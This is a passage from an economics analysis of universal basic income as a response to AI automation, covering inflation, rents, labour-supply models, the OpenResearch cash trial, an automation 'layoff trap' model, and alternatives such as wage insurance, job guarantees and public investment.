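Musk would reply that growth won't stay at 3%. In late 2025 he guessed that output would outgrow the money supply within three years, according to Fortune (2025). By June 2026 he said that money would stop being relevant (Rogelberg, 2026, *Despite his new trillionaire status, Elon Musk says money 'will stop being*), and Kanchwala, in *'Money Won't Matter In 2036'*, gives the date as 2036. It is too early to call the first forecast wrong, but inflation has risen from about 3% to 3.7% since he made it. In Fornaro and Wolf's model, automation raises inflation at first.

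### What constant velocity hides

The equation is true by definition, because velocity is GDP in current dollars divided by the money stock. It predicts inflation only if velocity is steady, and velocity sometimes changes. In 2020 the American money stock grew by about a quarter, but consumer prices rose by only 1.4%, because people held on to much of the new money. Velocity recovered over the next few years as they spent more of it.

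With real growth of 3%, a UBI worth 10% of GDP and paid with newly created money could leave prices stable if people kept saving enough of it. After ten years they would have to hold money worth almost 140% of GDP, twice today's ratio. This is possible, since Japan's money stock is about twice its GDP after decades of weak demand and almost no interest on savings.

YES! Magazine's *Universal Basic Income Is Easier Than It Looks* relies on a similar idea. It cites an estimate that most of a UBI would go into savings or repaying debt, leaving only about a sixth to spend on goods. But with so little spent, the UBI would do little to fund demand for what AI produces. Advocates need to use the same spending estimate when they discuss inflation and growth.

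Velocity can also rise. If people expect prices to go up by 11% a year, they have good reason to spend their money quickly, and inflation will then be higher than 11%.

### Price rises that stop and price rises that don't

Suppose taxes fund a new UBI, and the people who receive it spend more than the taxpayers would have. If the economy is already at capacity, the UBI might raise average prices by 3% in the first year. Spending stays at its new level after that, so it doesn't push prices up further. Inflation returns to its earlier rate, but average prices remain 3% higher than they would have been without the UBI.

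New money has a more lasting effect, because the government adds to it every year. If the payment stays at 10% of GDP, the 11% inflation in the example continues indefinitely. If the payment is fixed in dollars, money growth slows from 14% in the first year to about 6% in the tenth. By then prices have risen by about 80%, and the payment buys a little over half of what it did at the start.

Santens argues that some inflation from a UBI would be temporary and even useful, since higher food prices encourage farmers to grow more. He cites a pilot in India where prices fell as supply grew. The supply of vegetables can grow this way, but adding power stations and hospitals takes longer. A price rise that would have been temporary can also last if workers win higher wages to make up for it and firms raise prices again. This makes a calibrated basic income hard to adjust. A government that cuts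 the payment at the first price rise may act too early, but if it waits to see whether the rise is temporary, it may act too late, as many central bankers did in 2021.

### Replies to Musk

*What Elon Musk Gets Right and Wrong About Universal Basic Income* accepts that AI could make a generous payment affordable without inflation, but warns against counting on that every year. Widerquist expects the government will eventually have to discourage wealthier people from spending, and thinks a well-targeted tax would be the best way to do it. He also objects to Musk's new name, "universal high income", because UBI advocates have long wanted the highest payment an economy can sustain.

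Taxes need to be ready because the shortfall could be large even if AI succeeds. If AI raised real growth to 5%, far above the official forecast, and the central bank accepted 2% inflation, the money stock could grow by about 7% a year at constant velocity. The new money would equal 5% of GDP and cover half of an $11,000 UBI. The other half, around $1.6 trillion a year, would have to come from taxes or other savings. That is more than half of what the federal individual income tax raises. A legislature that waited for inflation before debating such a tax would probably act too late.

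In the National Review article *Universal Basic Income Could Worsen Inflation and Reduce Employment*, Joshua Bandoch and Kevin Corinth (2026) urge the new Democratic Congress to reject UBI and spend instead on work incentives, training and apprenticeships. They warn that nationwide payments could cost trillions of dollars a year, bring back high inflation and discourage work. Their inflation warning is a strong argument against large payments without matching taxes in today's economy. It is weaker against a UBI with matching taxes, because the trillions are a gross cost and the net cost is far smaller.

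*Elon Musk's Mistaken Call for a 'Universal High Income'* (Reason, 2026) also opposes the payments, but says Musk is almost certainly right that AI will lower prices, as other productive technologies have.

### Cheap goods without general deflation

That downward push may not lower prices on average. Suppose AI halves the price of things that make up 30% of household spending. If other prices don't change, the average falls by 15%, which is general deflation. But a central bank that aims for 2% inflation will try to support spending until the average rises by 2%, which requires all other prices to rise by about 24%.

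Something similar has already happened on a smaller scale. Adjusted for quality, American televisions cost less than a twentieth of what they did in 2000, yet overall consumer prices have nearly doubled. Most of the analysts whose views Fortune collected expect AI to make prices rise more slowly (disinflation), not fall.

Musk has also made the reverse argument, that if robots increase output, the government *must* issue money to prevent "massive disinflation". This is the closest he comes to saying that AI's output needs publicly funded buyers. The arithmetic supports part of this argument. If output grew by 14% a year while money and velocity stayed the same, prices would fall by about 12% a year, which would be very hard on anyone with a mortgage. New money could prevent that, and a UBI would be one way to supply it, but a central bank could first try cutting interest rates.

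### Rents and land

Some things will remain scarce no matter how productive robots become. In *What Would Henry George Say?*, Dramé (2026) accepts Musk's logic for goods that firms can make more of, but not for land, because its supply is fixed. The economist Henry George similarly warned in *Progress and Poverty* (1879) that landowners would collect much of the gain from progress.

When someone asked Musk how everybody could have a penthouse, he replied that they could if they wanted one, because output would be several orders of magnitude higher than today (eWeek's *Elon Musk Proposes ‘Universal High Income’ to Combat Rising AI Unemployment*). Robots may well be able to build many large flats with roof terraces, but each building has only one top floor, and there isn't room for all of the flats next to Central Park.

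Landlords probably wouldn't take the whole payment, though. Suppose a household has $3,000 a month and spends a third of it on rent. It and its neighbours then each get $300 a month from a UBI, and nobody builds more homes. If they all keep spending a third of their income on housing, the household's rent rises by $100, leaving $200 for other things. But if AI makes other goods so cheap that people have all they want of them, they may spend more of the extra money outbidding each other for good locations. The objection therefore becomes stronger as Musk's abundance gets closer.

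Most of the direct evidence comes from housing subsidies. Gabrielle Fack (2006) found that in France, an extra euro of housing benefit raised rents by 78 cents. Scott Susin (2002) estimated that American rent vouchers raised rents by 16% for poor households that didn't get them. But Michael Eriksen and Amanda Ross (2015) studied a later expansion of vouchers and found no effect on rents overall. Housing subsidies are likely to raise rents more than a UBI would, because recipients have to spend them on housing. But a UBI would reach far more people, so even a small effect on each household's budget could matter.

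Taxes would offset some of the pressure on housing costs. Phenomenal World describes a model by Khalil Esmkhani, Jack Favilukis and Stijn Van Nieuwerburgh of a tax-funded UBI in New York City, in which there is no inflation in the housing market. The UBI lets poorer tenants pay more, but the taxes leave richer ones able to pay less. The effect could still vary by area. Supporters of a British UBI, writing in The Jakarta Post (2023), accept that it may raise housing costs in left-behind areas because more money would flow into them. Some people might also use a UBI to leave an expensive city, since they would receive the same amount anywhere.

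Where planning rules allow it, higher rents lead developers to build more housing, and cheap robot labour would lower their costs. Where they don't, the government can tax the value of land. Landlords can't easily pass this tax on to tenants, because it doesn't reduce the amount of land and they already charge as much as tenants will pay. The tax could recover much of the $100 the landlord gained and help pay for the UBI, though it wouldn't bring rents back down. George supported a citizens' dividend from rising land values.

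## How a basic income affects work, saving and investment

The calculations so far mostly leave out the payment's own effect on how much an economy can produce. A UBI could reduce that capacity if it led people to work or save less, or increase it if the cash helped them find better jobs or start businesses.

### Why people might work and save less

Suppose someone earns $20 an hour and starts receiving $1,000 a month, or about $230 a week. She could drop one eight-hour shift a week, lose $160 in pay and still have more money than before. Economists call working less because of extra income the income effect. It would occur regardless of where the money came from.

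Taxes give her another reason to work less, called the substitution effect. If the government raises her tax rate from 20% to 40% to pay for the UBI, she takes home $12 instead of $16 for an extra hour of work.

People who receive a basic income may save less. Many households keep money aside in case someone loses a job, and a guaranteed income makes that less necessary. In an economy at full capacity, savings pay for machines and buildings, so lower saving leaves each worker with less equipment.

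*Universal Basic Income* (Jaimovich, Saporta-Eksten and colleagues, 2024) uses a model of the American economy to separate the effects of the payment from those of the taxes that fund it. It adds a UBI to existing welfare programmes, then reruns the model with a payment that needs no new taxes, as in Alaska. In the model, higher taxes cause about two-thirds of the damage from a UBI. Basic income pilots don't raise anyone's taxes, so they don't measure what may be the largest harm.

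### Why people might produce more

Many advocates expect cash payments to help people move into more productive work. A laid-off accountant with no savings may have to take the first job she is offered, perhaps in a warehouse. With a UBI she could hold out for a job that uses her skills, retrain, or risk opening her own firm. A few months without work could then lead to decades of higher earnings.

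A UBI could also draw people into work if it replaced benefits they lose when they get a job. Jaimovich and colleagues test this with a UBI that replaces about a third of the support for people outside the labour force. A modest UBI then makes the labour force larger, because people keep it when they start work. In this version, people's welfare is highest with a payment of about $340 a month, far less than most advocates want.

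### What the long-run models show

Three other models simulate the effects of a large American UBI until the economy has fully adjusted. Economists express welfare changes in these models as equivalent permanent changes in consumption, so a welfare loss of 6% is as bad as consuming 6% less for life.

| Model | Yearly payment | Source of the money | Output and capital | Welfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
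| Daruich and Fernández | $12,000 per adult | Higher tax on labour | Output falls by almost 20% | −22% |
| Luduvice | Existing income support, shared out equally | Consumption tax up 1.3 points | Output +13%, capital +15% | +2.8% |
| Luduvice | $12,000 per household | Consumption tax up 19.3 points | Both fall | +3.9% |
| Awal and Hashmi | $10,000 per adult | Income tax up by 43% | Both fall | −6.2% |
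| Awal and Hashmi | $10,000 per adult | Wealth tax of 2.2% | Capital falls | −2.1% |
| Awal and Hashmi | $10,000 per adult | Consumption tax up 7.3 points | Capital barely changes | +3.7% |

The bleakest results come from *Universal Basic Income* (Daruich and Fernández, 2022). In its model, parents decide how much to invest in their children's skills. A higher tax on earnings makes those skills less valuable, so parents invest less and fewer young people go to college. People who are already adults when the UBI starts lose the equivalent of 6% of their consumption, while later generations lose 22%. About half of the fall in output comes from less capital, and the rest from fewer hours worked and lower skills. When the model holds children's skills fixed, the long-run welfare loss is half as large.

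The UBI has better results in *The Macroeconomic Effects of Universal Basic Income Programs* (Luduvice, 2024), where it replaces programmes such as food assistance and tax credits for low earners. Sharing the same budget among everyone raises output by 13%. Some of the old programmes cut people off if they earn or save too much, so abolishing them encourages work and saving. But people who now rely on those programmes would also get much less help, which is partly why they work and save more. A more generous UBI of $12,000 reduces output but raises welfare more than the smaller one, because people value security and free time as well as goods.

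In Awal and Hashmi's model, more people start businesses under a UBI, even though higher borrowing costs reduce total investment. Workers and retired people gain on average, while entrepreneurs and college graduates lose. The welfare loss is much smaller with a fixed capital stock, which suggests most of the harm comes from lower investment rather than redistribution.

A consumption tax gives the best results in all three models, although it adds little to demand. Daruich and Fernández also find gains with this tax, but they attribute them to replacing taxes on labour. The country could make that switch without a UBI.

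### Why these models can't settle the demand argument

Like the Penn Wharton model, these models include no capacity that sits idle for lack of customers, so their results don't refute the claim that a UBI would bring such capacity back into use in a slump.

Lower saving by worried households who receive a UBI is also a drawback in the models but a benefit in the demand argument. Its effect depends on whether the economy has slack. An economy at full capacity builds fewer machines when households save less. If machines are sitting idle, the households' extra spending provides the missing demand, and firms may respond by investing more.

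Still, the models give a reason to worry about premise 4. In the invented town, output is $92,000 a week and capacity is $100,000. If a UBI closes the gap but lowers capacity by 5%, output rises to $95,000. If it lowers capacity by 20%, roughly as in Daruich and Fernández's model, output falls to $80,000 even though every machine is busy. With an 8% gap, a UBI raises output only if it lowers capacity by less than 8%. With no gap, as in most official estimates for the United States, any loss of capacity lowers output.

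These effects take different amounts of time. Extra spending can bring customers to idle shops within months. In Daruich and Fernández's model, people cut their hours at once, but capital declines gradually, and the workforce becomes less skilled over a generation, as less skilled children grow up and start work. A permanent UBI could therefore help during a slump but leave the country poorer thirty years later.

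### The OpenResearch trial

The best American evidence on work comes from a trial that Sam Altman helped to fund. Vivalt, Rhodes and colleagues (2024), in *The Employment Effects of a Guaranteed Income*, followed 3,000 people aged 21 to 40 in Texas and Illinois. From November 2020 to October 2023, a randomly chosen third received $1,000 a month, equal to about 40% of participants' average household income in 2019 ($29,900). The control group received $50 a month, which helped to keep them involved. The last main survey had a 96% response rate.

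The economists revised their results in January 2026:

| Outcome | Difference from the control group |
|---|---|
| Share with a job | −4.1 percentage points |
| Hours worked per week | −1.3 |
| Hours worked per week, including a partner's | −2.5 |
| Own income per year, without the payments | −$1,800 |
| Household income per year, without the payments | about −$3,200 |
| Average time between jobs | +0.8 months, from 7.8 |
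| Started a business | close to zero |

The effects look larger than they did at first, when the abstract reproduced in Marginal Revolution's *The employment effects of a guaranteed income* (2024) reported a fall of $1,500 in income and 2.0 percentage points in labour market participation. The estimated drop in employment also depends on the data source, ranging from 2.3 points based on participants' own answers to 6.6 based on employers' reports to the states. Vivalt and colleagues prefer the combined estimate of 4.1 points.

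The results give little support to the idea that cash leads to more productive work. Recipients were more likely to look for a job and apply for one, but they sent fewer applications and took longer to find work. The jobs they found were no better. Recipients earned 13 cents an hour less than the control group, a difference that could easily be chance, and the data rule out a gain of more than 58 cents. Recipients had more ideas for businesses and were more willing to take financial risks, but few started a business, and those businesses were small, such as printing T-shirts or running a vending machine.

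Participants didn't get significantly more education either. Those in their twenties may have studied a little more, which would explain why they also cut their work the most, but that result is too uncertain to rely on much. Participants spent most of the time they gained on leisure. Their partners cut their hours by about as much as they did, though *Income Shocks and Intrahousehold Dynamics* (Rhodes and colleagues, 2026) found little change in how households divided their work.

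For each dollar a household received, its other income fell by about 28 cents. This affects demand as well as supply, because the household is only 72 cents better off. If recipients spend 60% of any extra income, a payment of $100 raises their spending by $43 rather than $60. However, participants saved very little of the money, which supports the view that people spend monthly payments more readily than one-off cheques.

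Vivalt and colleagues think the results support both sides of the debate. The payments clearly reduced work, and they find no gain in skills or job quality to make up for it. But the recipients chose to spend some of the money on free time, which suggests they valued it highly. Tax revenue also fell by only about 4 cents for each dollar paid out.

A permanent UBI could reduce work more than the three-year trial did, since few people would give up a career for temporary payments, but it would also give people longer to retrain. The trial took place mostly while American employers were struggling to hire. In a slump, an unemployed person can take the job that someone else leaves, so the economy may lose no output. Recipients' spending might also create jobs. The trial can't measure either effect, but they may explain why Alaska's dividend had no clear effect on total employment.

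### Conflicting claims about the pilots

Supporters and critics of basic income read the wider evidence very differently. Economic Security Project's *Cash Works. So Do Its Recipients* (2026), based on more than 40 American pilots, argues that cash strengthens employment and reports that full-time work increased substantially among participants in nearly 60% of programmes. But many pilots began during the recovery from the pandemic, when full-time work was rising anyway. A before-and-after comparison can't separate the effect of the cash from that of the recovery, so the randomised trials are more useful.

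*What Can We Learn from Guaranteed Basic Income Pilots* (Corinth and Mayhew, 2026) collects 30 randomised trials with results on employment. On average, the share of people with a job rose by 0.8 percentage points. In the four trials that paid at least 500 people, it fell by 3.2 points. Half of the 30 trials paid 151 people or fewer, so chance could easily hide or exaggerate an effect of this size. On average, the trials also lost track of 37% of their participants.

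The large trials deserve more weight, but they have problems too. The largest trial, in Los Angeles, lost 55% of its sample. Corinth and Mayhew warn against using the pilots to predict the effects of a permanent national programme.

### Work that nobody pays for

Dur and Schöttner (2026), in *An Allocative Efficiency Rationale for a Universal Basic Income*, point out that people use some of their free time to look after parents, help neighbours and volunteer, whereas the usual studies treat an hour away from a job as lost production. Other people benefit from these services, which Dur and Schöttner call "social goods", but don't pay for them, so people provide too few and spend too long at their jobs.

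In their simplest example, leaving out public services, a person's wellbeing is

$$U = c + \gamma s + \mu\bar{s} - \theta(h^2+s^2+hs)$$

Here *c* is consumption, *h* is paid work and *s* is the social goods the person provides. The person gets satisfaction γ from each unit of *s*, and everyone gains μ from each unit of the average amount provided, *s̄*. The last term is the effort involved, which includes *hs* because a long day at work makes caring for someone in the evening more tiring.

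When people decide how to use their time, they ignore the benefit μ to everyone else. The government can't easily measure kindness and pay for it, but it can tax wages, which makes paid work less attractive. At an hourly wage of *w*, the best tax rate is

$$t^*=\frac{\mu}{2w}$$

The government uses the tax to pay for public services and shares out anything left over as a basic income. As an invented example in arbitrary units, suppose the wage is 10, μ is 2, γ is 8 and θ is 1. The best tax rate is then 10%, which cuts paid work from 4 to 3.33 and raises social goods from 2 to 2.33. The tax brings in 3.33 per person, so if public services cost 4 per person, everyone has to pay another 0.67. If the wage rises to 12, the best tax brings in 4.67, which leaves a basic income of 0.67 each.

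Everybody in the model has the same income, so this case for UBI doesn't rely on helping the poor. It doesn't rely on idle capacity either. The tax and the payment are useful because people make less for sale, which is the opposite of the demand argument. GDP would fall, but people could still be better off because GDP leaves out most of the care they give one another.

The evidence for this is mixed. Dur and Schöttner cite a German trial that paid 107 people €1,200 a month for three years. Recipients worked 1.3 fewer hours a week and reported better social lives and more volunteering, though not all of these gains were statistically significant. The American recipients may have spent more time socialising, but they didn't do more caring or community work. The theory predicts a basic income when wages are high, so this argument for UBI gets weaker if AI pushes wages down, as many UBI advocates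 fear.

### If AI does much of the work

Losing some human labour would matter less if machines did more of the work. The simple production function used to estimate potential output gives labour an exponent of 0.6 and capital 0.4. Suppose AI changes these to 0.2 and 0.8:

| Change | Output when labour's exponent is 0.6 | Output when it is 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 5% less labour | −3.0% | −1.0% |
| 10% less capital | −4.1% | −8.1% |

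The usual objection to UBI, that people would stop working, is therefore much weaker in a highly automated economy, but the objection that the taxes funding it would reduce investment is stronger. A tax that discouraged firms from building data centres and robots would do about twice as much damage as it does today, and a government would find it hard to avoid such taxes once most income went to capital. Taxing only unusually high AI profits might do less harm, if the government could identify them.

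Lower precautionary saving may matter less, though. In Awal and Hashmi's model, the richest fifth of households own 85% of all wealth before the UBI. If AI concentrates ownership further, most investment will come from people who aren't saving in case they lose a job, so a basic income won't change their plans much.

The production function also assumes that machines can replace any worker fairly smoothly. If AI can write contracts but can't wash a patient, a shortage of carers could hold back the whole economy. In the OpenResearch trial, people without a bachelor's degree seem to have cut their work the most. Many of them do physical work that AI can't yet do, so the lost hours could come from the jobs that still need people.

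Daruich and Fernández also test a UBI in an economy where people lose their jobs more often, using estimates from research on automation. A guaranteed income is worth more there, and the welfare losses are smaller but still sizeable. The test includes the risks of automation but not the extra output, so it probably makes a UBI look less affordable than it would be if AI made the country much richer.

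### Moving into new jobs

Reason argues that AI, like earlier machines, will create new jobs as it destroys old ones, but that people will need time to find them. It argues that a universal income would pay people not to look for work just when the economy most needed them to change jobs. In its view, many "would probably just stay home", so the policy would cause the joblessness it was meant to relieve.

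In the OpenResearch trial, cash made spells without a job about 10% longer, but most recipients who would have worked still did, and more of them were looking for jobs. They searched harder when the payments were about to end. However, no trial has paid anything close to Musk's "high income", and payments large enough to replace a good salary could have a much larger effect on work.

Mureithi replies that people may be stuck for reasons other than a lack of effort. The head of Germany's employment agency expects AI to remove about 800,000 jobs over 15 years and a similar number to appear, but a bank clerk may not have the skills for the new jobs or live near them. Economic Security Project's *Right on Time* (2026) claims that cash helps most during periods of change, when a small setback can do lasting harm. The trial gives this some support. In the control group, 12% of people moved to a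 different local labour market, and the share was 1.8 percentage points higher among recipients, though the places they moved to didn't have clearly better job prospects.

How much output is lost when people take longer to find work depends on how many jobs are available. If new jobs are plentiful, as forecast in Reason, the economy loses output for every month someone waits. If AI removes jobs much faster than it creates them, there won't be enough vacancies, and one person's delay leaves an opening for someone else. Reason's objection is therefore strongest in an economy that doesn't need a UBI to support demand.

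Unemployment benefit discourages people from taking a job more directly than a UBI does, because they lose it when they start work. Wage supplements encourage people to work. Vivalt and colleagues cite the Paycheck Plus programme, which topped up the pay of low earners without dependent children. In New York it raised employment by two to three percentage points in its second and third years, while in Atlanta the gain was about one point and could have been chance. Bandoch and Corinth prefer work incentives like this to a UBI. But a wage supplement doesn't help someone who can't find a job, and if AI leaves many people in that position, the supplement won't reach the households whose spending has fallen the most.

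## Basic income compared with other ways to support demand

Premise 5 is that a UBI supports demand better than the alternatives. However, Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas (2026) argue in *The AI Layoff Trap* that a UBI replaces some of the spending lost to layoffs but gives firms no reason to lay off fewer people.

### Why firms might automate too much

As in Fornaro and Wolf's paradox of productivity, a firm that replaces a worker with AI keeps the whole saving, while other firms bear most of the resulting loss in sales. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas model this with *N* identical firms that share an industry's sales equally.

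In one of their illustrations, a task costs 1 when a person does it and 0.30 when AI does it, so automating it saves 0.70. Laid-off workers get back 30% of their old wage, from a new job or benefits, and workers spend half their income on the industry's products. Each automated task therefore costs the industry 0.35 in sales. If seven firms share that loss equally, the firm that automated the task loses only 0.05.

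Firms automate the easiest tasks first, and each further task is harder to hand over. A firm stops when

$$s-\frac{\ell}{N}-k\alpha=0$$

Here *s* is the saving per task, ℓ is the industry's lost sales, α is the share of tasks the firm has automated, and *kα* is the cost of fitting AI to the next task. If *k* is 1, the firm automates 0.70 − 0.05, or 65%, of its tasks. If the seven firms decided together, they would count the industry's full 0.35 in lost sales and automate 35%.

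| | Tasks automated | Workers' income | Profit gained, as a share of the original wage bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| No automation | 0% | 100 | 0% |
| Firms decide together | 35% | 75.5 | 6.1% |
| Firms compete | 65% | 54.5 | 1.6% |

Both owners and workers do worse when the firms compete. But if only one firm limited its layoffs, it would still lose sales because of layoffs at the other six, and it would give up savings on wages.

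A UBI adds the same amount to a firm's sales however much the firm automates. If it adds 0.10 per task, profit is 0.10 higher at every level of automation, so automating 65% of tasks is still the most profitable choice. This is true even if the UBI replaces all the lost spending. An ordinary tax on profits doesn't change the firm's choice either, because it takes the same share of profit at every level of automation.

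In the model, a UBI still raises total spending, and Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas expect it to help households and cushion profits. Someone who wants AI to do as much work as possible and worries only about who will buy the output may not mind that the layoffs continue.

### What the result depends on

The model can't test whether a UBI would put idle machines to work, because its firms always make and sell the same amount. When people have less to spend, prices fall but output doesn't, and a UBI pushes prices back up. Customers who keep their incomes gain from the lower prices, but the model's totals for wages and profits don't include this gain.

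Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas also consider AI that produces more per task than a person does. Competing firms then automate even more to take sales from each other, although the level of automation that would be best for them jointly stays the same. They acknowledge that their measure counts money and so understates what people gain from the extra goods, which is an important omission in a debate about how to use AI's capacity.

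In the basic version of the model, owners spend none of their profits in the industry. If they spent half, firms would automate 61% of tasks instead of 65%. Falling wages also narrow the gap between what firms choose and the joint optimum, but don't close it. A UBI might widen the gap by raising profits and attracting new firms, but this effect is small in the example, where doubling the number of firms to 14 raises automation only to 67.5%.

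How the government pays for the UBI could matter more. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas recommend a tax on each automated task. In the example, a tax of 0.30 reduces automation to 35% and raises revenue equal to about 10% of the original wage bill, which the government could pay out as a UBI. A payroll tax on employers would increase automation, because it makes people more expensive relative to machines. They model only a UBI funded from general revenue, and warn that their results "should not be read as a verdict on all UBI designs".

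An automation tax is hard to administer because the tax authority has to measure automation, and firms may avoid the tax by moving work abroad. The tax also supports demand partly by reducing the use of machines, which is a poor fit if the problem is that machines stand idle.

### How the tools compare

Brookings' *Getting to all-of-the-above* (2026) sorts policies for workers into "brakes, steers, buffers, and shifts". An automation tax is a brake, and a UBI is closer to a buffer. The ratings below cover the main ways to support demand. They are rough judgements and assume an economy with some slack.

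| Tool | Spending per dollar of public cost | Prices | Incentive to automate | Speed | If mass job loss never comes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UBI | Medium | Up once capacity runs short | Depends on the tax | Weeks, once a system exists | Still costs a lot |
| Interest-rate cuts | No direct cost | Up | Slightly stronger | A year or more | No cuts needed |
| Employment subsidies | Varies widely | Down | Weaker if large | Weeks to months | Costly if every job qualifies |
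| Payments to displaced workers | High | Up once capacity runs short | Slightly stronger | Weeks to months | Cost stays small |
| Job guarantee | High | Up if it bids workers away from firms | Stronger for low-paid jobs | Months | Programme stays small |
| Public investment | High | Up at first, perhaps lower later | Little change | Often years | Leaves useful assets |
| Citizens' wealth fund | Low at first | Little change | Little change | Decades | Still pays dividends |
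| Basic compute | Uncertain | AI services may get cheaper | Stronger if people resell it | Fast if chips are idle | Depends on what compute is worth |

### Cutting interest rates

A rate cut costs the budget nothing and reduces what the government pays on new debt. While rates are well above zero, a UBI is hard to justify over a rate cut as a way to raise total spending. The central bank can also reverse a cut without taking away an income that people rely on.

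Lower interest rates mostly help people who can borrow or who own assets. A laid-off clerk with no salary won't get a mortgage, however low the rate. In slides for a Bank of England talk, the economist Anton Korinek calls monetary policy "a blunt instrument" when labour market disruption reduces demand in particular sectors. He prefers fiscal policy for that problem, which would leave the central bank free to focus on the economy as a whole.

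Cheap borrowing also makes machines easier to finance. That creates work for the people who build them, but it may speed up the automation that weakened demand. The case for fiscal help is strongest in the later stage of Fornaro and Wolf's model, when interest rates can fall no further.

### Subsidising jobs

Fornaro and Wolf suggest an employment subsidy, in which the government pays part of each firm's wage bill, or a cut in labour taxes. They would fund the subsidy with a lump-sum tax on capitalists.

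In the earlier invented example, automation cut output from 100 to 80, and a transfer of 10 to workers restored it. A subsidy worth a sixth of wages does the same. Workers receive 60, of which firms pay 50 and the government pays 10, so the subsidy costs the same as cash given only to workers. A universal payment costs slightly more, about 11, because a tenth of it goes to capitalists.

The subsidy's advantage over cash is that it also lowers firms' costs. In the simplest version of Fornaro and Wolf's model, where dollar wages are fixed, a 10% subsidy lowers prices by 10% at any given output gap. That would help most in the early, inflationary phase of automation.

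At full employment, though, the subsidy would reduce investment, much as a UBI would, because the central bank would have to raise interest rates to offset workers' extra spending. In a slump, either policy could encourage investment.

Fornaro and Wolf assume the subsidy is too small to change which tasks firms automate, but a larger one could. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas didn't test job subsidies, but their formula implies that paying firms 0.30 for each task a person still does would cut automation to 35%, the same level as the tax. The subsidy would cost about 20% of the original wage bill, while the tax would raise about 10%.

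Subsidies also pay for many jobs that would exist anyway. In 2020 and 2021, the American Paycheck Protection Program lent firms about $800 billion and forgave most of the loans if the firms kept paying their staff. David Autor and colleagues (2022) estimated that only 23% to 34% of the money went to workers who would otherwise have lost their jobs. Much of the rest went to business owners, who tend to save more of what they get than workers do.

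The government could attach conditions to its payments to get more for its money. Anthropic published a proposal from Abigail Ball and Oren Cass of American Compass, a think tank, for annual grants of $10,000 to employers who train people on the job. Requiring training might help people move into new work, but it would also delay payments, since employers would have to set up the training first.

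### Paying people who have lost work

Suppose 5 million Americans lose jobs that paid $60,000 a year. Replacing 60% of their pay would cost $180 billion a year. A UBI of $12,000 a year for every adult would have a gross cost of more than $3 trillion a year and replace only 20% of the pay these workers lost. The net cost would be much smaller, but most of the net gain would go to people with low incomes who haven't lost a job.

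Unemployed people also spend most of what they receive. Peter Ganong and Pascal Noel (2019) used bank records to follow Americans whose unemployment benefits ran out, and found that their spending fell by about 12% when the payments stopped. These people knew in advance when the payments would end, yet most had not saved enough to keep up their spending.

Bruenig (2026), in *Labor-saving technologies 🤝 the welfare state*, argues against panicking about AI because the tools for dealing with insecurity already exist and more productive technology makes them easier to afford. Most Americans don't have a job at any given time, because they are children, retired, ill or caring for someone, and the welfare state already supports many of them.

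The American programs have large gaps, however. Usually, fewer than a third of unemployed people receive unemployment benefits, which generally last no more than six months. In spring 2020, many states took weeks or months to process claims, while the first stimulus payments reached bank accounts about two weeks after Congress approved them. A universal payment is faster because nobody has to decide who qualifies.

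Wage insurance, which replaces part of the pay someone loses by taking a lower-paid job, could fill one of the gaps. For the product manager in Citrini's scenario, a scheme that covered half the loss would pay $67,500 a year. Few governments would be that generous, and an American scheme for workers displaced by trade capped payments at $10,000 over two years. Even so, Benjamin Hyman, Brian Kovak and Adam Leive (2024) found that workers who qualified for it were more likely to be employed soon afterwards and earned more in the long run.

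Suppose that, in the layoff-trap model, payments to displaced workers raise the share of lost wages they recover from 30% to 65%. Each layoff then reduces sales by less, so the jointly optimal share of tasks to automate rises from 35% to 52.5%. Firms automate slightly more than before, 67.5%, but the gap between their level of automation and the optimum shrinks by half because more automation is now harmless. For someone who wants to maintain both consumer demand and automation, this is a better result than the automation tax gives.

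The government could extend the payments to people whose pay has fallen and to graduates who can't find a first job, but each extension needs its own rules, and some people still wouldn't qualify under any of them.

### Guaranteeing work

Under a job guarantee, the government offers a job at a fixed wage to anyone who wants one. Spending on it rises when private employers cut jobs and falls when they hire again, without anyone having to estimate the output gap. In 2018, economists at the Levy Economics Institute proposed a guarantee for the United States at $15 an hour, which they expected to employ up to about 15 million people. If all of them worked full-time, their wages would come to roughly $470 billion a year.

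The best evidence on how such programmes affect the wider economy comes from India, where a national scheme promises rural households up to 100 days of paid work a year. Karthik Muralidharan, Paul Niehaus and Sandip Sukhtankar (2023) studied a reform that improved how one state ran the scheme and was introduced in random order across subdistricts with about 19 million people. Households in the scheme earned 14% more, and 86% of the gain came from work outside the scheme. Private wages and employment rose, partly because workers could turn down bad offers and partly, it seems, because people had more to spend locally.

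A rich country might not get the same result. In rural India, a few landowners often dominate hiring, so they can raise pay without cutting jobs. In a competitive labour market, a generous guaranteed wage would draw people away from private firms, which would then have to raise prices, automate or close.

A country can set up a large work programme quickly. In 2002, during an economic collapse, Argentina launched one that enrolled about 2 million people within roughly a year and paid them in return for 20 hours of work or training a week. Finding useful work is harder than enrolling people. A laid-off lawyer may be a poor carer, and giving lawyers paperwork that AI could do is in effect just giving them cash. But if there are parks to restore and old people to visit, the country gets work done that under a UBI would depend on recipients choosing to do it unpaid. People who can't work would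 still need another source of income.

### Public investment

When the government buys something, the whole purchase counts as spending at once. In the invented town, $2,400 of public purchases would raise output by as much as the $3,000 payment, because residents save $600 of the payment. This advantage shrinks if the government buys imported equipment.

Public investment can also add the capacity that AI lacks. A government can pay for a power line, which households can't build with a UBI, and more electricity would let more data centres run. Public investment is the only tool in the table that deals directly with machines that are idle for lack of power.

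Power lines are slow to build. Developers proposed SunZia, a line that carries wind power from New Mexico to Arizona, in 2006 and began construction in 2023. A government that starts such a project in a slump may not hire electricians until the next boom. Repairs and maintenance are quicker, and a list of approved projects would help work start sooner.

The long-run benefit depends on what the government buys. Juan Antolín-Díaz and Paolo Surico (2025) studied more than a century of American public spending and found that spending on research and development raised productivity and output for a long time, while the effects of other public investment faded sooner. Research and power lines are still useful if mass job loss never comes, unlike a stimulus cheque that arrives in a boom.

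### Shares and computing time

*Controlling the capital after AGI* (Trammell and Ho, 2026) compares ways to share income after artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI and robots that can do nearly all human work. It orders the proposals by how much control they give citizens over capital. A UBI gives citizens very little control beyond their votes. A sovereign wealth fund makes the state a shareholder, and "universal basic capital" gives people shares of their own.

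Control over an income could affect demand, because people spend a secure income more freely than one they expect politicians to cut. Some people fear that a UBI would become insecure once the rich no longer needed anyone's labour. Trammell and Ho think this fear may be too fatalistic, since rich countries already pay large sums to elderly and disabled people. They also point out that people could use a UBI to buy shares, though many might buy too few.

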